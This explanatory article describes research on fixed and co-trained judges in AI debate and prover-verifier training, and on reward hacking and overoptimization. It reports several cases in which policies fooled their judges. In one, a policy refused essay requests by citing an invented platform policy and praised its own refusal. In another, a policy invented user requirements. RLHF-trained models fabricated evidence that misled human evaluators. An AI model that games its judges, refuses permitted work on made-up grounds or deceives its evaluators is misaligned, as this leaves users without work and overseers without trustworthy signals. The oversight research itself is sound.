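# Fixed and co-trained judges in debate and prover–verifier training

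## Who is trained in an oversight game, and what it means to freeze the judge

Debate and prover–verifier training both train AI systems on tasks whose results a supervisor cannot easily check. In both, a model writes an answer or an argument, a judge reads it and gives a verdict, and the verdict sets the model's reward. The judge can be a person, but in most experiments it is a language model, usually one that is weaker than the models it evaluates or knows less about the question. Researchers classify these methods as part of *scalable oversight*, the search for supervision that still works once AI systems outperform their supervisors.

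Training updates the models that write the arguments and may also update the judge. A developer can freeze the judge, so that it applies the same standards throughout training, or retrain it on the other models' output. This choice affects how easily a model can win by fooling the judge and whether training needs correct verdicts from another source.

### The training loop

One pass through the loop goes as follows.

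1. The training program draws a question from a dataset, for example a mathematics problem.
2. One or more models write a response: a solution, a criticism of a solution, or an argument for one side.
3. The judge reads the question and the responses and gives a verdict, either a plain choice or a probability.
4. A fixed rule turns the verdict into a number for each model, its reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts each model's weights so that text of the kind that earned a high reward becomes more likely.

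The loop then repeats with new questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this loop at Google DeepMind on problems similar to those in an American mathematics competition. Their judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. The judge received the finished text but not the reasoning that the model in training produced beforehand.

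Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes its reward from an AI judge, while reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes it from an automatic check against an answer key. Kenton and colleagues ran both on the same problems and treated RLVR as an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve. They point out that anyone with an answer key would train on it, so their judge-based runs kept the key out of training and used it only for measurement. Labels that come from a source independent of the judge, such as this key, are called the *ground truth*.

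### The games and their payoffs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original debate game. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the debate ends, without considering everything about Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

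In that version, both agents choose what to argue and may give the same answer. Many later experiments assign the sides instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories and had one debater defend the correct answer while the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

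In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The answer is correct half the time, and the model earns its reward when the judge believes it. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline to see what the opponent contributes in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds a stronger baseline, *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers side by side but neither consultant has seen the other's. Comparing debate with double consultancy separates the value of rebuttal from the value of hearing two sides.

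In the generator–critic debates of Kenton and colleagues, the generator proposes a solution and the critic comments on it. A longer version adds a rebuttal by the generator. If the judge's votes give the generator a reward of *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*. The critic therefore gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and this incentive proved stronger than the critic's instructions. In one prompt, the critic was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm solutions that had no material flaw. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything.

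Unlike in all of these, the judge in the prover–verifier game, called the verifier, has a reward of its own. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", so their interests conflict only when the right answer is no. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They instructed a single prover to be either helpful, earning reward for correct and convincing solutions, or sneaky, earning reward for incorrect and convincing ones. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (*completeness*) and rejects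 every incorrect solution that an adversarial prover of the same kind can produce (*soundness*).

A debater's or consultant's reward can be computed from the judge's verdict alone, without ground truth. In the game of Kirchner and colleagues, the rewards for both the prover and the verifier depend on the correct answer.

### Reward, judge accuracy and correct answers

At least three numbers measure whether a training run worked, and they often diverge. The reward is the signal the learning algorithm receives. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that agree with ground truth. The third is the correctness of the trained model's answers, which is what its eventual users care about.

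When Kenton and colleagues trained a generator without a critic, its reward kept rising while its answers and the judge's verdicts both got worse, a pattern known as reward hacking. They also describe concurrent debate experiments by another group in which the generator became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. This can happen because the generator still gains by being correct as long as the judge accepts correct solutions somewhat more often than wrong ones, even if the critic lowers its overall reward by getting most solutions rejected.

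Not every experiment can measure all three. When the experimenter assigns the debaters their answers, as in the reading-comprehension debates, the correctness of those answers is not evidence about the debaters. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues therefore report a debater's *win rate*, how often the judge sides with it, alongside judge accuracy. Measuring the win rate requires no ground truth, but it does require varied opponents, because two copies of the same model split their wins evenly however skilled they are.

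Judge accuracy has a weakness of its own when most of the answers are correct, since a judge that accepts nearly everything will then be right nearly all the time. For this reason Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Call a verdict a true positive (TP) if the judge accepts a correct answer, a false positive (FP) if it accepts a wrong one, a true negative (TN) if it rejects a wrong one and a false negative (FN) if it rejects a correct one. Write *A* for the number of answers the judge accepts (TP + FP), *R* for the number it rejects (FN + TN), *C* for the number of answers that are in fact correct (TP + FN) and *W* for the number that are wrong (FP + TN). Then

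$$
\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times C \times W \times R}}
$$

The value is 1 when every verdict is right, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Suppose two judges each read 100 solutions, of which 90 are correct.

| | Lenient judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (TP) | 88 | 80 |
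| Correct solutions rejected (FN) | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 1 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| MCC | 0.14 | 0.60 |

For the lenient judge, the numerator is 88 × 1 − 9 × 2 = 70 and the denominator is the square root of 97 × 90 × 10 × 3, about 512. The two judges have the same accuracy, but they would reward a model very differently for being correct. Under the lenient judge, a correct solution wins 98% of the time and a wrong one 90%, so being right raises the model's chance of winning by only eight percentage points, compared with 79 under the discerning judge.

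MCC still depends partly on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If only half the solutions in a batch are correct and the discerning judge's two acceptance rates stay the same, its MCC is 0.79 instead of 0.60. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over training, but a modest fall could occur because the generator has improved, without the judge being fooled. It therefore makes sense to read the MCC curve together with the accuracy of the answers.

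### From a frozen judge to one that never stops learning

A fixed, or frozen, judge receives no updates while the debaters or provers train, though it may have been trained extensively beforehand.

Some judges have had no training for the task. Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge a policy from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Khan and colleagues also used existing models as judges and only prompted them. They did not train their debaters either. To make a debater more persuasive, they sampled several candidate arguments, sixteen in the main comparison, and used a preference model to select the one most likely to win. Their results therefore concern selection among outputs, which is a milder pressure than reinforcement learning.

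Other researchers train the judge once and then freeze it. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues first trained a judge to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. They then held the judge fixed while an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two earlier debate studies before using it to reward debaters. They did this because the original model gave overconfident probabilities, which make a poor reward signal, and agreed with consultants 72% of the time although consultants are right only half the time.

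Kirchner and colleagues retrain the judge, a verifier, between rounds and keep it fixed while the prover trains. In each round, they first train the verifier on solutions that include those of earlier provers, then train the prover against it. Every new verifier starts from the same initial weights, so the rounds differ only in the verifier's training data.

At the opposite extreme from a frozen judge is one that is updated throughout training. Anil and colleagues alternated between updating the prover and the verifier, and on their simplest task they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. But after joint training, they froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it, to test whether the verifier had learned to check proofs or only to recognise a *tell*, an incidental feature of the prover's messages that happened to accompany the right answer.

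"Debate training" without further qualification usually means training with a fixed judge. In the original proposal, the judge is a person and only the agents learn. Irving and colleagues expected that human time would run short and that a *reward predictor*, a model that imitates human verdicts, would judge most debates. The predictor might well need new human verdicts as the debates change, but it would still be trained to predict what a person would decide rather than what is true. They considered training the agents and judge together on true labels a particularly bad test of debate because "it assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

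There is also a theoretical reason to freeze the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the game by the verifier *V* and the question *x*. The first debater's payoff is the probability that *V* accepts after hearing both sides, and the second debater's is one minus that probability. A proof that honesty wins therefore applies to a particular *V*. If a developer changes the judge during training, the debaters are playing a different game, and the guarantee carries over only if the new judge meets the same conditions.

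Anil and colleagues reached a related result about who commits first. If the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the specific problem, and the prover then responds optimally, the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. A frozen judge has the advantage of committing first, but freezing it doesn't ensure that its strategy is good, and the theorem requires the best one available.

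People keep proposing to refresh the judge because a language model in that role has systematic errors, and reinforcement learning is an efficient way of finding them. If some phrase or mannerism wins undeserved verdicts, a fixed judge will reward it every time it appears, whereas a judge retrained on labelled examples of it might stop. Kenton and colleagues mention online updating of the reward model as an alternative to their approach. They expect debate to scale better, because the critic grows more capable along with the generator and so can give the judge better help. This is a forecast, since none of their runs retrained the judge alongside the generator.

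A fixed judge keeps whatever weaknesses it starts with, so the models it judges can learn to exploit them at any point in training. A co-trained judge can learn to correct its weaknesses, but it needs labels to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues used school math problems, which have known answers. Debate was invented for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarizing a very long document or doing open-ended research. Anyone who wants to update the judge on these tasks has to explain where the labels will come from and why they are more trustworthy than the judge's own verdicts.

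## How optimisation exploits a fixed judge

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, but training changes how often they come up. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the judge errs only on some unusual kind of answer, the error has little effect at first, because the model in training (the *policy*) rarely writes such answers. But if the judge rewards them more than correct answers, training will make them common.

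### Rare errors become common outputs

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A fixed judge accepts plain correct answers with probability 0.80 and plain wrong answers with probability 0.30. It also has a rare weakness: it accepts wrong answers written in an emphatic tone with probability 0.90. Before training, the policy produces these three kinds of answer 60%, 38% and 2% of the time, so its average reward is

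$$
0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.38 \times 0.30 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.612
$$

The judge's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 74.8%.

| | Before training | Partway | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answers | 60% | 92% | 10% |
| Plain wrong answers | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| Emphatic wrong answers | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| Average reward | 0.612 | 0.802 | 0.89 |
| Judge accuracy | 74.8% | 75.0% | 17% |

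The judge's three acceptance rates are the same in every column. The middle column follows from a standard idealisation of reinforcement learning, in which training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Plain wrong answers disappear first because they score far below the others, and most of their share goes to correct answers. Emphatic answers then replace most of the correct ones because they score slightly higher, 0.90 against 0.80. The share of correct answers climbs to 92% and then falls to 10%, while the reward rises throughout.

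A check before training would probably have missed the problem. Emphatic answers account for only 1.8 of the judge's 25.2 percentage points of error, and a sample of 100 answers would contain about two of them. With enough training, the result depends on which kind of answer the judge scores highest, which is hard to predict from its average accuracy on ordinary answers.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the problem to the judge compressing many qualities into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. They argue that automatic answer checks partly share this flaw, because checking the final answer doesn't distinguish sound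 reasoning from a lucky guess.

### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rose and fell in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Their judges were *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then froze them and optimised a policy against them. They used the gold model's score as the ground truth.

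They optimised the policy either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the frozen judge picks its favourite. The gold score *R* followed a different curve in each case:

$$
R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)
\qquad
R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)
$$

Here *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

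$$
\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}
$$

where π₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before optimisation and π(*y*) its probability afterwards. In the emphatic-answer example, treating each kind of answer as one outcome, the KL divergence is 0.44 partway through and 3.25 late in training, so *d* is 0.67 and then 1.80. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to a thousand samples and then tested it at 60,000, so that part of the curve was a genuine prediction.

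The coefficient α sets how much true quality the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. True quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-*n*, halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moved the peak further out and made it higher. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much fresh data helped substantially. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although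 two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If a judge's score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing high-scoring answers would partly select for noise, so the policy would still improve, but less than its score suggested. For true quality to decline, the judge must make another kind of error. For example, it might have learned from examples in which longer answers were always better, then have to score answers far longer than any of those. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to account for most of β. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and that the laws may not hold for policies that can. Debate training rewards persuasion directly, so their curves are a doubtful guide to how far a capable debater can safely be optimised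 against a fixed judge.

Later work has confirmed the overall shape, but the exact formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results don't favour the logarithmic form. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

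The missing formula for data came from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$
\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}
$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the KL divergence the policy may spend. The reasoning is simple if the quality of answers follows a bell curve. The best of *N* random answers lies about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the average. Spending *K* is like choosing the best of about e^*K* answers, and *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, so they cannot identify a winner from a larger pool. Optimisation beyond about log *M* therefore has no information behind it.

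To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest judge, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger judges, the square-root form fitted best. Under either formula, the peak rises slowly with more data. In the square-root version, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. They tested selection and reweighting of existing answers, without training a policy. Their theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a judge that receives new labels on answers the policy has started to write.

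### Judges that reason before they score

More recently, researchers have hoped that a judge that reasons before giving its verdict will be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions with no answer key, such as requests for essays. Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning is visible, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues froze each judge, trained three policies against it for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score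 the results.

All the judges that gave immediate scores were hacked. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. By contrast, gold scores kept rising for policies trained against the distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was hacked less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the policies trained against it still got worse.

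Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict which judges would hold up. In the table, 100 would be perfect agreement.

| Frozen judge | Agreement before policy training | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell (reward hacking) |
| 14B, immediate score, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Fell (reward hacking) |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell (reward hacking) |
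| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two judges with agreement of about 86 led to opposite results. A developer who chose a judge from the table by test score alone would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with marking criteria.

Liu and colleagues read the output of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped doing the tasks, so the rising gold scores did not reflect better answers. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, the policy refused and cited a platform policy against writing essays. It then inserted a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and wrote out an invented policy that forbade exactly this request. The gold judge repeated the invented rule in its reasoning and gave the response a 9. The policy used the same strategy in all of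 the more than 100 examples they inspected. The judge's instructions already told it to look for text crafted to win a high score, and rewriting them to target this pattern did not help.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

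The policy therefore hacked the reasoning judges too. They had learned to judge from the gold judge's reasoning, and the policy found a weakness they shared with it. The gold judge's scores could not reveal this because it was also being fooled. The experiment included no opponent, so it does not test whether a debate critic would have exposed the policy cited in the output as invented. It does show that an 8-billion-parameter policy can find ways to deceive much stronger judges without training against them.

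### People as judges

People may also be vulnerable to text optimised against an imitation of their judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's verdicts, then trains the policy against that model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether answers from policies trained this way would fool people as well, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). For reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on human verdicts about similar question-answering arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing each problem's two simplest tests, which resembled how the study's human evaluators checked code.

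Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers within three minutes, and ten students with programming experience judged code within ten minutes. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
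| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although correctness barely improved. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

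Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this finding in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, may explain much of the result. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. If they are right about the bugs, the evaluators' mistakes still show that optimised text can mislead people under time pressure, but not that ordinary RLHF tends to produce such text. The time limits also matter, because the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and evaluators given only three minutes were wrong over 40% of the time even before RLHF.

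### What the obvious remedies need

The results on reward-model size and the larger Qwen3 judges both show that a stronger judge postpones the decline. In scalable oversight, however, a stronger judge may not be available. The reasoning judges also depended on copying the reasoning of an existing, better judge, and they inherited at least one of its weaknesses. Scoring answers with them took at least as much computing power as producing the answers, and using them to compare pairs made training about six times slower.

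Early stopping means ending training near the peak of true quality. In the emphatic-answer example, a developer who stopped at a KL divergence of 0.44 would get 92% correct answers. It is hard to know when to stop, because the judge's score keeps rising past that point. Kenton and colleagues could tell when their single-player runs went wrong because they had an answer key. A developer without one could find the peak on similar tasks that do have answers and assume that it falls in the same place on the real task. Relying on a second judge instead is riskier, because in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, its rising score would have been a reason to keep training.

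A drift penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between them from the reward. In the example, a penalty weight of about 0.13 would hold the policy at the 92% mix, while a weight of 0.018 would let it reach 90% emphatic wrong answers. The smaller weight gives the higher reward, so choosing the right weight again requires some measure of correctness. The penalty also limits good and bad changes alike, and a small, targeted change can still alter behaviour a great deal.

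In experiments, the penalty has done little more than stopping early would. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the policy's score from the frozen judge at a given distance without measurably improving true quality, though they suspected that this depended on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and reward hacking occurred at every weight.

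Gao and colleagues also estimated what a developer could gain by replacing the judge periodically. Suppose training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a reward model trained on fresh human labels for each stage. Adding up the stages gives

$$
R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)
$$

which is an improvement of β*d* log *k* over a single frozen judge. Four stages would add about 1.4β*d*. The estimate assumes that both coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that distances simply add up, which they did not test, and it must fail when the stages become very short. It also requires new labels that are accurate on the very answers that fooled the previous judge.

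## Judge accuracy as debaters improve: the reading-comprehension experiments

The policies that fooled their judges in the experiments above had no opponent to contradict them. Debate adds an opponent, and its supporters hope that as both sides become more persuasive, the judge will find the truth more often, even if nobody updates the judge. Most of the early tests of this idea used questions about short stories.

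### Hidden stories and assigned answers

The questions come from QuALITY, a public dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers mostly choose its hard questions, which people answer correctly when they have unlimited time but often miss when they can only skim. Both debaters can read the story, typically several thousand words long, but the judge cannot. In most versions of the experiment, a program checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, and the judge is told to trust only the quotations that pass. Hiding the story simulates a gap in expertise, because the debaters know something the judge doesn't, even though they may be no more capable.

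The experimenter usually assigns one copy of a model to defend the correct answer and another copy to defend a wrong one, so the experiments measure how often the judge picks the correct answer, not how often the model itself would pick it. A rise in accuracy means the arguments have become more useful to the judge or the judge has become better at evaluating them.

Judge accuracy still affects which answer a debater would do better to defend if it could choose. If the judge sides with the correct answer 77% of the time, the debater would win more often by defending that answer, provided it could identify it. None of these studies trained a model on that choice. Arnesen and colleagues measured it once, before reinforcement learning, and their debater chose the correct answer 66% of the time. They had not trained it to answer questions, so the figure may understate its ability to identify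 the correct answer. On questions where the debater preferred the wrong answer, the judge was still right 65.7% of the time after reading a debate.

To compare debaters' skill, researchers pair different debaters, have them swap sides, and convert the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A debater with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its debates. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately when it defended correct answers (*E*ᶜ) and wrong ones (*E*ʷ). When two copies of the debater meet, these ratings predict the judge's accuracy:

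$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^{C} - E^{W})/400}}
$$

When a debater's rating is 200 points higher for arguing the correct side than the incorrect side, the judge is right 76% of the time. If training makes the debater 100 points more persuasive on both sides, the gap and the judge's accuracy stay the same. A trick that works equally well for true and false answers therefore has no effect on accuracy, which rises only if training helps the correct side more.

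Four studies used this setting but treated the judge differently. The earliest is *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), and the latest is *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025).

| | Main judge | What the judge learned from | Updated as the debaters improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Correct answers, paired with the current debater's arguments | Yes |
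| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No training for the task | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Human verdicts on arguments by people and GPT-4-Turbo | No |
| Reedi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | No training for the task | No |

### Training the judge alongside the debaters

Radhakrishnan started the debater and the judge from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to engage with each other over several rounds. The debater's reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, so a decisive win earned more than a narrow one. Radhakrishnan then updated the debater using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On some of the questions, the judge also learned to predict the correct answer from the arguments the debater had just written.

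The training set had 1,586 questions, and the test set had another 500. For comparison, a "blind" judge was trained on the same questions but given only the question and the two answers.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve, so the main judge must have become better at using the arguments. Each figure in the middle column averages over debaters of different strengths, so the 4.6-point rise reflects the judge's training. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy when the judge was held constant, and suspected that the models were not yet capable enough to show one. The experiment is therefore evidence that a judge can learn from labelled debates, but not that stronger debaters make the truth easier to find.

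In a comment on the update, Radhakrishnan also described an early example of debaters exploiting a fixed judge. In initial runs, only the debater was trained. When arguing for the wrong answer, it began by conceding that the other answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that the passage supported its own. The judge strongly favored arguments in this form. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, though the comment gives no figures.

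The judge could have solved this problem by learning to ignore the phrase and weigh the evidence, or by learning that the phrase usually accompanies a wrong answer. Either would raise accuracy on the 500 test questions, because the same debater wrote the arguments there too. Radhakrishnan proposed a more demanding test as future work. The judge and debater would train together on tasks with known answers, then the judge would be frozen while the debater continued training on a new task. If accuracy rose there as well, the judge would have learned something that carries over to tasks without labels.

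### More persuasive debaters without training

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to select the most persuasive of several candidate arguments. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so the selection favoured arguments it found convincing. They also had a model criticise and revise each argument, which helped less than picking the best of several candidates. Combining these methods with four underlying models gave them 20 debaters. They rated the debaters on 291 questions and measured the judge's accuracy on 400 others.

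Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. More persuasive debaters had a larger gap between their ratings on correct and wrong answers, as follows from the formula. The pattern also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although these judges were less accurate. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending correct answers.

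The main comparison, with the strongest debaters and consultants, used only 47 questions so that people could judge them too.

| | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered most of the accuracy the model lost without the text. The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 people, whom the researchers had selected for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. These judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the story questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

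Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every debate and consultancy that a human judge got wrong. In 74% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. This suggests that better debaters would have helped these judges. Human judges were also less accurate in a separate test with two weaker debaters. But that test used different questions, and the two debaters produced similar results although GPT-4-Turbo had rated one far above the other. Humans and language models may differ in what they find persuasive.

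The trend with the language-model judges is also hard to interpret. A debater's underlying model was the strongest predictor of its rating, so much of the trend reflects differences between GPT-4-Turbo and less capable models, and those differences go beyond persuasiveness. Arnesen and colleagues note that the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters. They add that the judge agreed with the best consultants over 90% of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

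As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo tended to pick longer arguments even when they were worse, and it sometimes changed its verdict when the debaters swapped positions. Khan and colleagues kept these weaknesses from affecting the result by limiting the length of each argument and running every debate in both orders. These precautions were sensible, but they only work for weaknesses that the experimenters already know about.

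### Self-play against a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues came closer to the original proposal by training the debaters against a fixed judge. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, which came from Khan and colleagues and from a 2023 study of human debaters by Michael and colleagues. Roughly 10% of these verdicts favoured the wrong answer. The judge was not updated after fine-tuning, so it never learned from the speeches of the debaters it rewarded.

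The debater was Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than the judge. It first learned to imitate earlier debate speeches, then practised against itself. For each of the debater's two turns, the program sampled two versions of the speech, which produced four complete debates. The judge reported its confidence in the debater's side for each debate. Each second speech received the confidence from its own debate as its score, and each first speech received the average from the two debates that followed from it.

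Training used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Ordinary DPO records only which output won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the margin. If the two speeches earned average confidence levels *C*₀ and *C*₁, the target probability of preferring the first was

$$
P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(C_0 - C_1)}}
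$$

A pair of speeches that earned 0.80 and 0.60 gave a target of 80%, while a pair that earned 0.62 and 0.60 gave only 53%, so near-ties had little influence. Training ran for two rounds, each adding about 7,500 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions.

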